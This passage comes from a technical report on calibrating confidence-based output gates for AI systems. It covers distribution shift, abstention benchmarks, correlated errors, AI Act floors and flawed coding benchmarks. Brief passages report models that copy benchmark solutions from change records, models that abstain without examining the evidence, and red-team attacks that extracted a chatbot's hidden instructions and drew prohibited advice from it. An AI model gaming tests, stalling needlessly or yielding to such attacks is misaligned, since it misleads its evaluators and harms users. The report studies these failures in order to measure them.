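A change of prompt alone can break the second assumption. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step before answering. With the old threshold, the error rate among released answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold, set on answers to the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style had little effect. Since nobody can tell in advance which edits are harmless, a fail-closed policy would treat the guarantee as void after any change of prompt or model until someone recalibrates the gate.

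Wrong labels can shift the threshold in either direction. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5% and the error rate dropped almost to zero. Most answers were right, so random flips mainly created false errors and made the gate stricter. The dangerous mistake is labelling a wrong output as right. If reviewers overlook half of all errors, a gate certified at a 2% error rate may have a 4% error rate among the outputs it releases. Labels can also measure something other than correctness. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so their error limits for that test apply to similarity and only indirectly to truth.

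Distribution shift is the hardest of the three to rule out. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested gates on two language models in nine shifted settings, three times each, with a target error rate of 10% and a δ of 10%. If the guarantee had held under shift, the error rate should have exceeded the target in about three of the 27 tests per model at most. The proposed method, which includes a monitor for shift, exceeded it in four tests on one model and six on the other. Its average error rates, 5.2% and 6.2%, were again below the target despite these failures. A gate without the monitor exceeded the target in five and three tests, so the monitor brought no clear benefit.

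Split conformal prediction, a popular technique, did worse, with average error rates of 24.5% and 12.1%. It produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one, across all cases. It was not designed to limit the error rate among the answers a gate releases, so developers cannot rely on its guarantee for that purpose.

A shift in the data can also make a safeguard block answers it should release. Salem and colleagues applied thresholds set on MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC questions. The safeguard released 29% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and none from the other two models. With 500 labelled ARC questions, the share released for Llama rose to 70%. With 25 it was zero, because 25 cases are too few to support a 10% error limit even if all the answers are right.

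If a developer knows how the population has changed, reweighting the calibration cases can restore a guarantee. In the experiment with more hard questions, each hard question would get a weight of 1.5 and each easy one about 0.5. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a version of this and warns that large weights may require a larger calibration set, because the result then depends mostly on a few cases. If the developer has to estimate the weights, the proof must be extended to account for estimation errors. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of cases that are missing from the calibration set.

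Tan therefore makes monitoring for shift a condition of using a statistical gate and requires recalibration after any material change in the population or the model. The monitoring needs fresh labels, because confidence scores alone are not enough to detect that confident answers have become less accurate.

### Comparing a gate with the process it replaces

A gate can meet its error target and still do worse than the people or software it replaced. Tan gives a condition that rules this out:

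d_gate − d_M ≥ P(E) × [q_M(E) − η − γ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- d_gate is the probability that the gated process, including its fallback, delivers an output that meets the real requirement, and d_M is the same probability for the old process.
- E is the event that the gate releases the AI's output, so P(E) is the coverage.
- q_M(E) is the old process's error rate on the cases that the gate releases.
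- η is the share of released outputs that fail the written specification.
- γ is the share of released outputs that meet the specification but not the real requirement.

The new process is at least as good as the old one if q_M(E) is at least η + γ. The formula gives a minimum because some outputs that fail the specification may still meet the real requirement. If a sound checker tests every output against the specification, as with the geometry checks on Tan's wing spar, η is zero and only γ remains.

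Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims and the gate releases the AI's decision on 700 of them. Of those decisions, 2% break the written rules, and another 1% follow the rules but are wrong. The insurer's staff used to make mistakes on 8% of all claims, but on 4% of the 700. The improvement is at least 0.7 × (4% − 2% − 1%), or 0.7 percentage points, which is seven more correct decisions per 1,000 claims.

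If the insurer had used the overall figure of 8%, it would have expected 35 more. Gates tend to release easy cases, which staff also handle well. If the staff had been wrong on only 2% of the 700, the formula would give minus seven. The gate could then be making things worse, even though the staff's overall error rate was four times the gate's 2%.

The result assumes that, on the cases the gate withholds, the fallback delivers an acceptable output as often as the old process would have unaided. A withheld case that never gets a decision counts as a failure. In the example, staff now handle the 300 withheld claims. If being rushed or influenced by the AI's rejected draft raises their error rate on those claims by three percentage points, they make nine more mistakes, which more than cancels the gain of seven. Tan suggests hiding the rejected draft from the reviewer, or having the reviewer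 decide before seeing it, but treats this as supporting evidence, not proof.

The formula also counts all errors alike, so seven fewer small mistakes would outweigh one more disastrous one. It also requires the old process's error rate on exactly the cases the gate releases, which few organisations have. The insurer could measure this rate by giving staff a random sample of those claims without showing them the AI's decision. In the example, the staff's error rate must be at least 3% for the gate to do no harm. If staff made 12 mistakes on 300 claims, the observed rate would be 4%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound would be only about 2.3%, too low to show that the requirement is met. The insurer would need a sample of about 1,000 claims, with 40 mistakes, to raise the lower bound to 3%.

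## Experiments on whether a model's confidence can carry a threshold

A language model's confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones well enough for an output gate to use it. But models are poor at applying a threshold given in their instructions, so separate software should compare the confidence score with the threshold. The developer also has to set the threshold using the kind of questions the model will be asked in use, because a threshold that works on one set of trivia questions can fail on another.

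### Signals that a gate can read

Token probabilities are the confidence signal that needs the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability. A gate can multiply these probabilities, average them or take the lowest. A low value may mean only that the same answer could be worded in several ways.

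Training a model to give answers people want, after it has learned to predict text, can also distort its confidence values. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts for GPT-4, an older model, showing that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a similar effect in four families of small open models. Training on preferred answers widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by nine percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

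A gate can also ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but the models in Moon's tests gave nearly every answer a very high figure. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the raw scores, a and b, that the model gives to the next tokens "True" and "False":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

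Equal scores for "True" and "False" give a confidence of 50%, and a lead of two for "True" gives 88%. The weakness is that a gap in the model's knowledge can make a wrong answer look right when the model checks it.

Dong and Shinnou used agreement between repeated answers, which does not require the model to rate itself. One measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Five answers with the same meaning give zero, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model without the relevant knowledge tends to produce arbitrary answers that conflict from one attempt to the next. Measuring agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and generating five answers takes about five times as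 much computation as generating one.

A trained verifier is a separate model, or an add-on to the model being checked, that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right. It can be accurate on questions like its training examples but poor on others. Using a second model as a judge avoids that training, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the first model.

The gate can also look for documents that support the answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used automated checks of this kind to build a test from research papers. They counted an option as wrong only if the paper contradicted it for the place, time and conditions in the question, because a claim the paper doesn't mention may still be true. A gate that blocks every unsupported claim will therefore block some true ones. If the gate ignores place, time and conditions,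 it may accept a finding from the wrong region or season as support.

### Ranking and calibration

A signal ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are right, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only release all its answers or none. System B gives its right answers a confidence of 60% and its wrong answers 50%. A threshold of 55% would release all 80 right answers and no wrong ones, even though System B is badly calibrated. A developer who set System B's threshold at 90%, expecting 90% accuracy, would release nothing.

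Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and System B has a perfect 1. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, so a developer who chose by Brier score would pick System A (0.160) over System B (0.178), even though System A's confidence is useless for a gate.

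Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. The developer fits a curve that maps each confidence score to the accuracy observed on labelled answers. If the curve always rises, the ranking of answers stays the same. Improving the ranking requires a better confidence signal. Without one, the safeguard can meet a strict accuracy minimum only by withholding many correct answers.

### Training a selector to choose answers

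*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows how much ranking matters for coverage. The experiment used Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions. One gate used P(True), recalibrated on 500 labelled questions. Another used a selector, a verifier trained on 8,000 of the model's answers and then recalibrated in the same way. The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85% on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA.

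| Method | Coverage | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| P(True), not recalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibrating P(True) improved its Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left its AUC at 0.779. The selector raised the AUC to 0.852. At the 85% threshold, the recalibrated P(True) gate released two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about 21% of the 2,000, with an error rate of 11.3%. Refitting the P(True) curve on the same 8,000 labels hardly changed the results, so the extra labels alone do not explain the gain.

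They also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or abstain. Across twelve runs, none of the three changes they tested produced a consistent gain. The scoring may be part of the reason. A right answer earned 1 minus the threshold, a wrong one lost the threshold, and an abstention earned zero. The training compared each response with others to the same question. If every response was an answer, a higher threshold lowered all the scores by the same amount, so the comparison did not train the model to be more cautious.

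### Deciding before answering

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. They tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on maths and science. To find out what each model could solve, they had it attempt every question five times.

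Training the models to imitate the correct decision label often badly damaged their ability to solve problems. On average, they kept only 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, preserved all of it. When a gate relies on the same model to answer and to judge itself, training the model to judge can therefore change the ability it is supposed to assess.

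After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 on maths in macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both decisions. Agreement among five full answers scored 0.78, the lowest token probability 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. Deciding in advance was therefore about as accurate as these signals, and it didn't require writing full answers first. Science was harder, with scores between 0.57 and 0.69 across the six models.

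A model can skip about the right number of questions and still skip the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or skip were right, whereas attempting every question would have been right 81.8% of the time.

The maths test also counted a question as solvable if any of the five attempts was right, so a model could be scored as correct for taking on a question that it gets wrong four times out of five. An operator who needs 95% accuracy would have to retrain the model with a stricter definition of solvable.

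### Questions that a model should not answer

Some questions have no right answer or lack the information needed to find one. If a vet prescribes a drug at 5 mg per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, the model should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that the models should not have answered. Those questions had missing details, false premises, outdated information or unclear intent, or their answers were unknown or depended on opinion.

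The models nearly always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers, and almost never on a medical set with missing information. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on maths and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain.

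Those scores are out of date, since the models tested included GPT-4o and o1. The software that classified the responses matched human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Newer models are much better at spotting missing evidence, but some abstain too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models questions about satellite images, which the models retrieved and examined with software tools. Twelve of the questions lacked sufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times.

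| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 runs | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score in the middle column, but it made 95% of its abstentions on recognition questions without having viewed an image. It typically abstained after two tool calls, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 made about twelve first. An operator who measured only how often a model abstained on impossible questions would miss this problem.

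Wilcox and colleagues tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. Models could abstain on either version. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

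The test shows that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model detects when the right answer is missing. The small increase does not prove that the models' responses failed to reflect their uncertainty. If a model was never exposed to a finding, abstaining is reasonable in both versions, even though the benchmark counts one of those abstentions as an error.

### Whether ordinary scoring rewards guessing

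Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

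"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces made-up answers to pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will make up at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Later training can teach it to abstain instead, but only if abstaining doesn't lower its score.

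Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs three points. Answering then gains 0.2 points on average if the model is 80% sure, and loses 0.2 if it is 70% sure.

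Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. They first added a gate that asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the two responses were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gate cut wrong answers from about 28% of all questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. The safer system would therefore score ten points lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

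When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the gate raised all four models' scores at every penalty. The models also abstained more as the confidence target rose. But without the gate, all four scored below zero at targets of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by never answering. The article notes that users rarely state a confidence target, so good results with stated rules may not carry over to everyday use.

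### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon tested the proposal on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a target of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher target.

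A model might fail this test because it misjudges its chances of being right or because it doesn't apply the threshold. To separate the two problems, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, along with the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B did better, at 0.46, but raising the target from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 points.

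Other experiments also found that models' actions did not fully follow their confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence changed little as the penalty for errors rose, and they kept answering when abstaining would have scored better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's confidence tracked its error rate closely, and the model abstained more when its confidence was low. But when instructions set a threshold, a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

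Training has not reliably taught models to adjust to a confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the target during training, yet the rate of made-up answers hardly differed between targets. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on targets of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at a target of 30% but 31% at the stricter 50%. After training on four targets, it answered fewer questions as the target rose.

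A small change to the prompt made both versions answer most questions. At a target of 75%, the version trained on two targets answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". The version trained on four targets did the same. A gate that depended on this learned behaviour would therefore fail open when a prompt asked for shorter answers.

Comparing the score with the threshold in separate software avoids this problem. With recalibrated P(True), the twelve models answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold (71% accuracy), 17% at 75% (82% accuracy) and 4% at 90% (89% accuracy). For any model, raising a threshold enforced this way cannot increase the share of questions answered. Larger models may need this separation less, since the frontier models in the Kalai experiment did respond to stated targets, but those models also answered too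 often at high targets.

### When different models make the same mistake

Agreement between two models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, a gate releases an answer only when they agree, and, in the worst case, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%, so about 1.2% of released answers are wrong. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on 5% and both are right on 85%, so about 5.6% of released answers are wrong.

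*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that, when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. Choosing the best available model as a judge can therefore make the judge less independent of the model it checks.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was often much higher, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong option. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

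The effect also appears in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. A vote could still help a gate that withholds disputed answers, but an operator would have to measure how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

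### Moving a threshold to new questions

Gates that did well on familiar questions often failed on another test. Without recalibrating its selector, the October 2026 study moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. At the 85% threshold, no more than 15% of released answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were, and the selector released only 4.3% of answers. The true error rate was probably lower, because the grading required an exact match. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. But the sample was not representative, and even after the corrections there was no clear evidence that the selector did better than always abstaining.

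Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. A threshold of 75% released 29% of answers, and fewer than 75% of those were right. When Moon calibrated on PopQA and applied the result to TriviaQA, the gate was too cautious. An operator who has to reuse a threshold should therefore prefer one set on harder cases, though recalibrating is better.

Recalibration can be useful without a large sample. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%, a gate calibrated on 100 labelled questions did worse than always abstaining, while one calibrated on 200 did better. Using all 2,540 available questions improved it only a little further. These results describe the gate's average performance, and guaranteeing a limit on selective risk can require many more cases.

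Laboratory results can help a developer choose a signal, but the developer has to set the threshold using labelled cases of the kind the gate will screen. Most of these experiments used short questions with known answers. For a radiology report or an insurance decision, the developer would first have to define what counts as an error, then check that the signal still ranks good outputs above bad ones.

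## Checking a floor against an external benchmark

An external benchmark can show that a system falls short of its performance floor, or that the floor is too low. Public benchmarks are often weak evidence for either, because few match a system's intended purpose and their answers may have been in the model's training data. Providers learn more from testing with unpublished questions in the system's field, especially if they repeat the test whenever the system changes.

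### Two questions and three yardsticks

Suppose a provider sets a floor of 85% for a system that sorts insurance letters, and the system passes with 88%. If rival products score 96% on the same letters, or the clerks who used to sort them got 94% right, the floor is too low. Repeating the test on the same system would not reveal this.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but providers can choose their own. The easiest option is a published test set. Anyone can run it, and it gives comparable scores for many systems, but its weakness is that model developers can also read it.

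An independent laboratory can instead run a test with questions it keeps private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation works this way, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that handle both images and text. Its first subject areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so the insurer would need a different test. The tester's independence can also be in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

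Comparing the system with the people or process it would replace, on the same cases, shows whether the change would make things worse. But this benchmark can be too low. For example, if clerks got 70% of letters right, that would not justify a floor of 71%.

A provider still has to turn the comparison into a number. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists "better than baseline" without an absolute threshold as a common gap in compliance with the AI Act. If the clerks' 94% is the reason for the floor, the provider should write down 94% and how it measured that figure.

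### A formula for the threshold

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a way to combine an outside yardstick with the provider's own claims. They turn the AI Act's requirements into software checks that run before each release. For robustness, the system must pass at least this share of a set of adversarial tests:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

- τ_floor is the lowest acceptable level in the field, taken from the state of the art.
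- τ_baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation.
- δ is the largest drop from that level that the provider will tolerate.

With a floor of 0.90, a baseline of 0.95 and a tolerated drop of 0.03, the threshold is the larger of 0.90 and 0.92, which is 0.92. A new version that scores 0.91 is above the floor, but the gate blocks it because it is more than 0.03 below the 0.95 the provider claimed. If the provider had claimed only 0.91, the baseline minus the tolerated drop would be 0.88, so the floor of 0.90 would apply.

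The gate records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. This improves on an unexplained constant in a script and gives "appropriate" in Article 15 a definite meaning for one system.

The formula also gives providers a reason to claim less. A provider that documents 0.93 instead of 0.95 lowers its own threshold from 0.92 to 0.90. The threshold can also fall gradually if the provider updates the baseline after every release. A version that scores 0.92 passes and becomes the new baseline, so the next version needs only 0.90. Keeping the original baseline unless someone justifies a change would prevent this gradual decline. Once the threshold calculated from the baseline falls below the floor, only the floor protects users, so their protection depends mostly on how the floor was set.

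Paul and Nandy suggest taking the floor from a published benchmark such as HELM, a broad test of language models, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. But they measure the system on attacks chosen for the application, so a score of 90% on HELM doesn't indicate whether 90% on those attacks is good. The floor and the measured score must come from the same test, or from tests shown to be equally hard.

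"State of the art" also cannot mean the highest published score, because then only the current leader would pass, and every other provider would fail whenever the leader improved.

### What a score of 460 out of 500 proves

Suppose the system in the example gets 460 of 500 test questions right. Its score is exactly 0.92, so it passes under the formula, which compares the measured score with the threshold without allowing for luck.

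The Wilson lower bound is a standard allowance. For a score p on n questions, it is

[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. With p = 0.92 and n = 500, the bound is about 0.898. The data therefore do not establish even the floor of 0.90. (The exact binomial bound is slightly lower still.) A system whose true accuracy was exactly 90% would score 460 or more about 8% of the time.

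To get a lower bound of 0.92, the system would need 470 right answers out of 500. Under that rule, a system that really is 95% accurate would still fail about 13% of the time. With a larger test of 2,000 questions, 1,860 right answers (93%) would be enough, and a 95% accurate system would almost always pass. A milder rule would require a score of at least 0.92 and a lower bound of at least 0.90, which takes 462 right answers out of 500. That seems a sensible compromise if the floor marks the level below which people could come to harm and the higher threshold exists mainly to catch a decline.

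Whether the provider needs the allowance depends on what it claims. *New Report*, NIST's statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. If a contract requires 92% on these 500 questions, 460 correct answers are enough, but if users will ask other questions, the provider needs to use the lower bound. NIST warns that two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without a clear difference in generalised accuracy.

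### Two systems in use

Paul and Nandy tested their checks on two company systems. One was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day from a library of 84,000 documents. They class it as high-risk because it helps to assess creditworthiness. Its operator rebuilt the document library three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. Over that period, the hallucination rate, meaning the share of answers with made-up content, rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, even though the model's weights had not changed.

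The increase is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, 7.1% of 500 is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average of several runs. The documents may not be the only cause of the increase, because the operator also edited the chatbot's prompt template three times over eight weeks.

The system's pass rate fell from 96.8% to 92.9%, counting an answer without a hallucination as a pass. With a tolerated drop of three percentage points, the formula would set the threshold at 93.8% and block the new version, which a 90% floor alone would let through.

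The check that caught the problem compared a digital fingerprint of the document library with the one recorded at the last assessment, and it flagged the first rebuild. A changed fingerprint shows only that the documents have changed, so somebody still has to run the 500 questions to find out whether the answers got worse.

The chatbot's operator had never tested it against attacks. When Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks, they got it to reveal its hidden instructions 23% of the time and to give prohibited advice 8% of the time. They report that both results failed the threshold but do not give its value. An attack success rate of 8% is a pass rate of 92%, which would just meet the threshold in the worked example. Readers therefore cannot check the verdict on prohibited advice, even though the purpose of the method is to publish such numbers.

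The other system wrote marketing texts, about 3,500 a day. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs, but it let through 34% of 150 test claims that were technically true and still misleading. A floor of 95% would therefore pass the filter on one test and fail it on the other. For a company that writes advertisements, the misleading claims are surely the more relevant test. (Article 15 does not apply to this system, which is not high-risk.)

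The software found the same problems as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, eight in the chatbot and four in the marketing system. For the chatbot, it took 18 hours of staff time instead of 72. This is good evidence that the checks save work but weak evidence that the thresholds are right, because the failures depend on Paul and Nandy's own reading of the Act, as they acknowledge. Two systems are also a small sample. The paper gives 2 August 2026 as the compliance deadline, but the EU has since moved it to December 2027 for systems like the chatbot.

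### Whether the questions match the purpose

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and 32.4% included a comparison with people.

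A test can look relevant but omit the cases that matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones. An accounting software provider could set a floor of 95% on such an exam and still learn little about how the model will handle its customers' invoices.

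The review also found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose questions, and 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test. The low rate of random sampling weakens the calculation for 460 out of 500, because the Wilson bound accounts for chance variation in questions drawn at random from a larger population. If the designers picked whatever questions were easy to obtain, the bound does not cover the resulting bias, and adding more questions from the same source does not reduce it.

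The percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately. The review covered articles up to 2024, so more recent benchmarks may be better, but two prominent programming tests suggest that the problems persist.

### Faulty questions and memorised answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Before publishing the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each candidate problem. Developers then used the scores for about 18 months to show how good their models were at programming.

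In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

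In total, 82 problems are flawed, or 16.4% of the set. If a model can pass these only by having memorised the answers, the highest score possible without memorisation is 83.6%. A floor of 90% on this benchmark would then admit only systems that had memorised answers.

Models may have memorised the problems, which researchers call contamination. It raises a model's score on the test without making it equally good at new work. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its identification number alone. All these models are now old, but the problems and their solutions are still public.

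Providers that build on another company's model may be unable to check for contamination. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a system for screening job applicants. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they report that the provider of such a system can struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. Without knowing what was in the training data, the provider cannot rule out that the model scored well on a benchmark partly because it had memorized test items.

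Independent testing does not fix a benchmark with bad questions. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, presents the group's own runs on 484 of the problems, so the scores do not depend on developers' reports, but it still labels the benchmark "flawed".

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It retracted the recommendation in July, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated process, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers classed 249 that way. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. Even the lowest of these estimates would change the meaning of a 90% floor.

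Some of the broken tasks made the benchmark too easy because their hidden tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, while the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks left 531 sound ones. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

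Label errors and contamination can therefore push a score in opposite directions, and a provider cannot assume that they cancel out. Before adopting a floor from a public test, the provider should at least inspect a sample of the questions its system failed and a sample of those it passed.

### When every good system scores 97%

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that it no longer separates them. SWE-bench Pro came close to saturation in eight months, as the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A floor of 50% would have excluded every model at the start of that period and been far below the top scores by the end.

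Saturation matters less for a floor than for a ranking, since a provider only needs to know whether its system is good enough. But a high average can hide failures that matter in use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. Eighteen models attempted every question six times.

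The table gives two results for each of the five leading models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column is an estimate of how often a model would get all four versions right on four attempts each, or 16 right answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
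| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five leading models score 96% to 98% on single tries and average about 86% on the stricter measure. A 95% floor on single tries would admit all five, but a 90% floor on the stricter measure would admit only GPT-6.2 Astra.

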